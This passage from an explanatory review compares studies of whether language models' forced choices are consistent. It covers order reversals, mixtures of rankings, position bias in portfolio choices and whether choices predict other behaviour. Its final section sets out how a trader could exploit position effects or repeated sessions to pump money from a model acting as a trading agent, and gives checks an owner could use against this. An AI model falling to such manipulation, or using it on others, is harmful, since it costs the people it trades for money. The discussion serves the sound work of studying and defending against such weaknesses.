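In five of the 30 cases, at least 17 of the 21 preferences reversed when the order was switched, meaning the model favoured the same position both times. In one of these cases, Grok's answers in the second order were decisive on every question, so a high choice probability doesn't guarantee that the model is responding to the content. Wasson and colleagues didn't test what caused these reversals. The first situation was always labelled number 1, so position and label could both be involved.

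When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a weak ordering and a mixture of rankings. In all four, physical harm ranked as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. None of Gemini's individual sets had fitted a mixture, but its average did. Averaging can easily have this effect because cycles that run in opposite directions cancel out, as they do when researchers pool different people's choices.

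Wasson and colleagues call the average ranking an artefact. It is a poor guide to how a model will answer a particular question, but it probably reflects some shared tendency, because averaging unrelated answers would be unlikely to give four models nearly the same ranking. That tendency may have more to do with how severe the acts are than with principle, since people rated the physical harms as more serious than the disloyal acts in every block.

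### Why the two papers disagree about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues find that mixtures of rankings often describe models well, while Wasson and colleagues find that they rarely do. The two groups used different models and questions, but they also meant different things by "mixture" and tried to fit different data.

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of choice | Repeated complete answers | Probabilities of the first token |
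| Instructions and order | Four versions and both orders combined | One version, each order separate |
| Errors within a ranking | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Standard | Predicts better than one noisy ranking | Fits exactly |

Whether a model's choices count as consistent depends heavily on how much error the test allows. Suppose a model chooses x over y 99% of the time, y over z 99% of the time and x over z 97% of the time. It looks almost perfectly consistent, but 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, which is above the triangle inequality's limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings fits its choices exactly. At least three of the eight decisive sets in Wasson and colleagues' data fail the mixture test, but a mixture that allowed for small errors would probably fit them easily.

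Combining answers to different prompts pushes the results in the other direction. If a model follows one ranking when the options appear in one order and another when they are reversed, the combined answers are a mixture of two rankings, even if the model never draws a ranking at random. Chawla and colleagues tested for violations within each order and set of instructions but fitted their mixtures to the combined answers, so the rankings in those mixtures could partly reflect the prompts. Wasson and colleagues' results show how much this can matter, since mixtures fit most of the models they tested once they combine the data.

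Sampling complete answers could also reveal variation that first-token probabilities miss. A reasoning model might mention the children in one draft and the lawbreakers in another, then choose accordingly. Such differences in reasoning could plausibly make a model shift between rankings when the prompt stays the same. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Chawla and colleagues also found several rankings in Qwen 2.5 14B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first.

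Fitting the mixture with errors separately to each prompt and order would largely settle the disagreement. If several rankings still predicted hidden pairs better than a single ranking did, changes in the prompt could not explain the difference.

### Position effects and gradual changes

Buchanan and Foster measured position effects by offering 12 models a choice between two identical investment portfolios, labelled A and B. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at roughly 58% to 42%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B picked the same position almost every time. Using random labels hardly changed the results, which suggests that position mattered more than the letters.

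They corrected for position by averaging score gaps instead of choices. In the earlier example with a bonus of 1.5, A leads B by 2.5 when A comes first and trails by 0.5 when B comes first. The average lead is 1, the true difference between their scores. Averaging the choices would give a tie, since each option wins once.

After this correction, the models looked very consistent. Buchanan and Foster took sets of three portfolios in which a model's first two choices implied the third, and checked whether its third choice matched. Eleven of the 12 models matched at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time. Every model also favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one worse on both counts.

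Each portfolio consisted of two numbers, its expected return and its standard deviation, so the researchers could vary them gradually. The models' preferences changed smoothly as one portfolio improved relative to another. For the seven open-weight models, a simple formula that rises with return and falls with risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the corrected score gaps. The remaining variation reflects the formula's failure to fully describe the models rather than sampling noise, because a model computes the same scores every time it gets the same prompt.

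The same formula shows how much the noise differs between models. If one portfolio is worth a point more than another on the formula's scale, Gemma 4 31B chooses it about 81% of the time at a temperature of 1. Llama 3.1 8B chooses it only 51% of the time, although both models rank the two portfolios the same way. Lowering the temperature would make Llama choose the higher-ranked portfolio more often without changing its preferences.

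The models did much worse when the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly inferior to both of the others. With independent logit noise around fixed values, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other should stay the same. They typically changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 31B and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most stable model on this test. A change in the odds doesn't necessarily change which portfolio the model favours, but it can when the two are close.

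Buchanan and Foster think an option's position has little economic importance, because it decides the choice only when the options are nearly the same. That is reasonable for portfolios described by two numbers. The reversals Wasson and colleagues found suggest that position can matter much more in questions without such a clear scale.

### Do the choices predict other behaviour?

If a model's forced choices reveal a real preference, they should help predict what it does in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether each model named the option with the highest estimated utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time.

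The remaining answers could reflect sampling noise or a difference between naming an option and choosing from two. Asking the open question many times would help to distinguish the two. If a model usually named the same lower-ranked painting, noise would be an unlikely explanation. Wasson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the moral values that models reported didn't predict their later judgements. Consistent answers to one kind of question may be a poor guide to answers to another kind, and naming a painting is very different from acting on a preference.

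### Could a trader exploit a model?

Buchanan and Foster mention money pumps as a reason to worry about cycles, as do Wasson and colleagues. But all four of these studies used isolated questions rather than a sequence of trades, so they can't show how much money a model would lose.

Repeated queries would help a trader exploit a model, because each new session has the same weaknesses and no memory of earlier trades. If the model accepts a bad offer only 1% of the time, a trader who can try 100 separate sessions has a 63% chance of at least one acceptance. With an open-weight model, he can also test thousands of wordings on his own copy before he makes a real offer.

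Position effects could let a trader take money from a model, as a stable cycle would. Suppose a model values A and B equally but treats being listed first as worth $2. The trader offers "swap A for B and pay $1.90, or keep A", and the model swaps. He then offers "swap B for A and pay $1.90, or keep B", and it swaps back. The model has A again and $3.80 less. This works at a temperature of zero, and even though the model has no cycle once the order of the options is balanced.

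The model's owner can use repeated queries too. If a model gives the better answer 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers will be right about 98% of the time. Taking a majority removes sampling noise but not order effects or stable cycles. The owner can stop the trader in the example by asking about each offer in both orders and accepting only if the model swaps both times, because the model keeps A when "keep A" comes first. This check would not detect a stable cycle, because the model would make the same choice in either order.

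A model that trades on someone's behalf would also usually have a record of its earlier trades. It might detect from the record that it was back where it started with less money, or the earlier swaps might make it more likely to keep swapping. An experiment on this would have to keep all the trades in one conversation and compare the losses with those of a model that sees each offer without the earlier ones.
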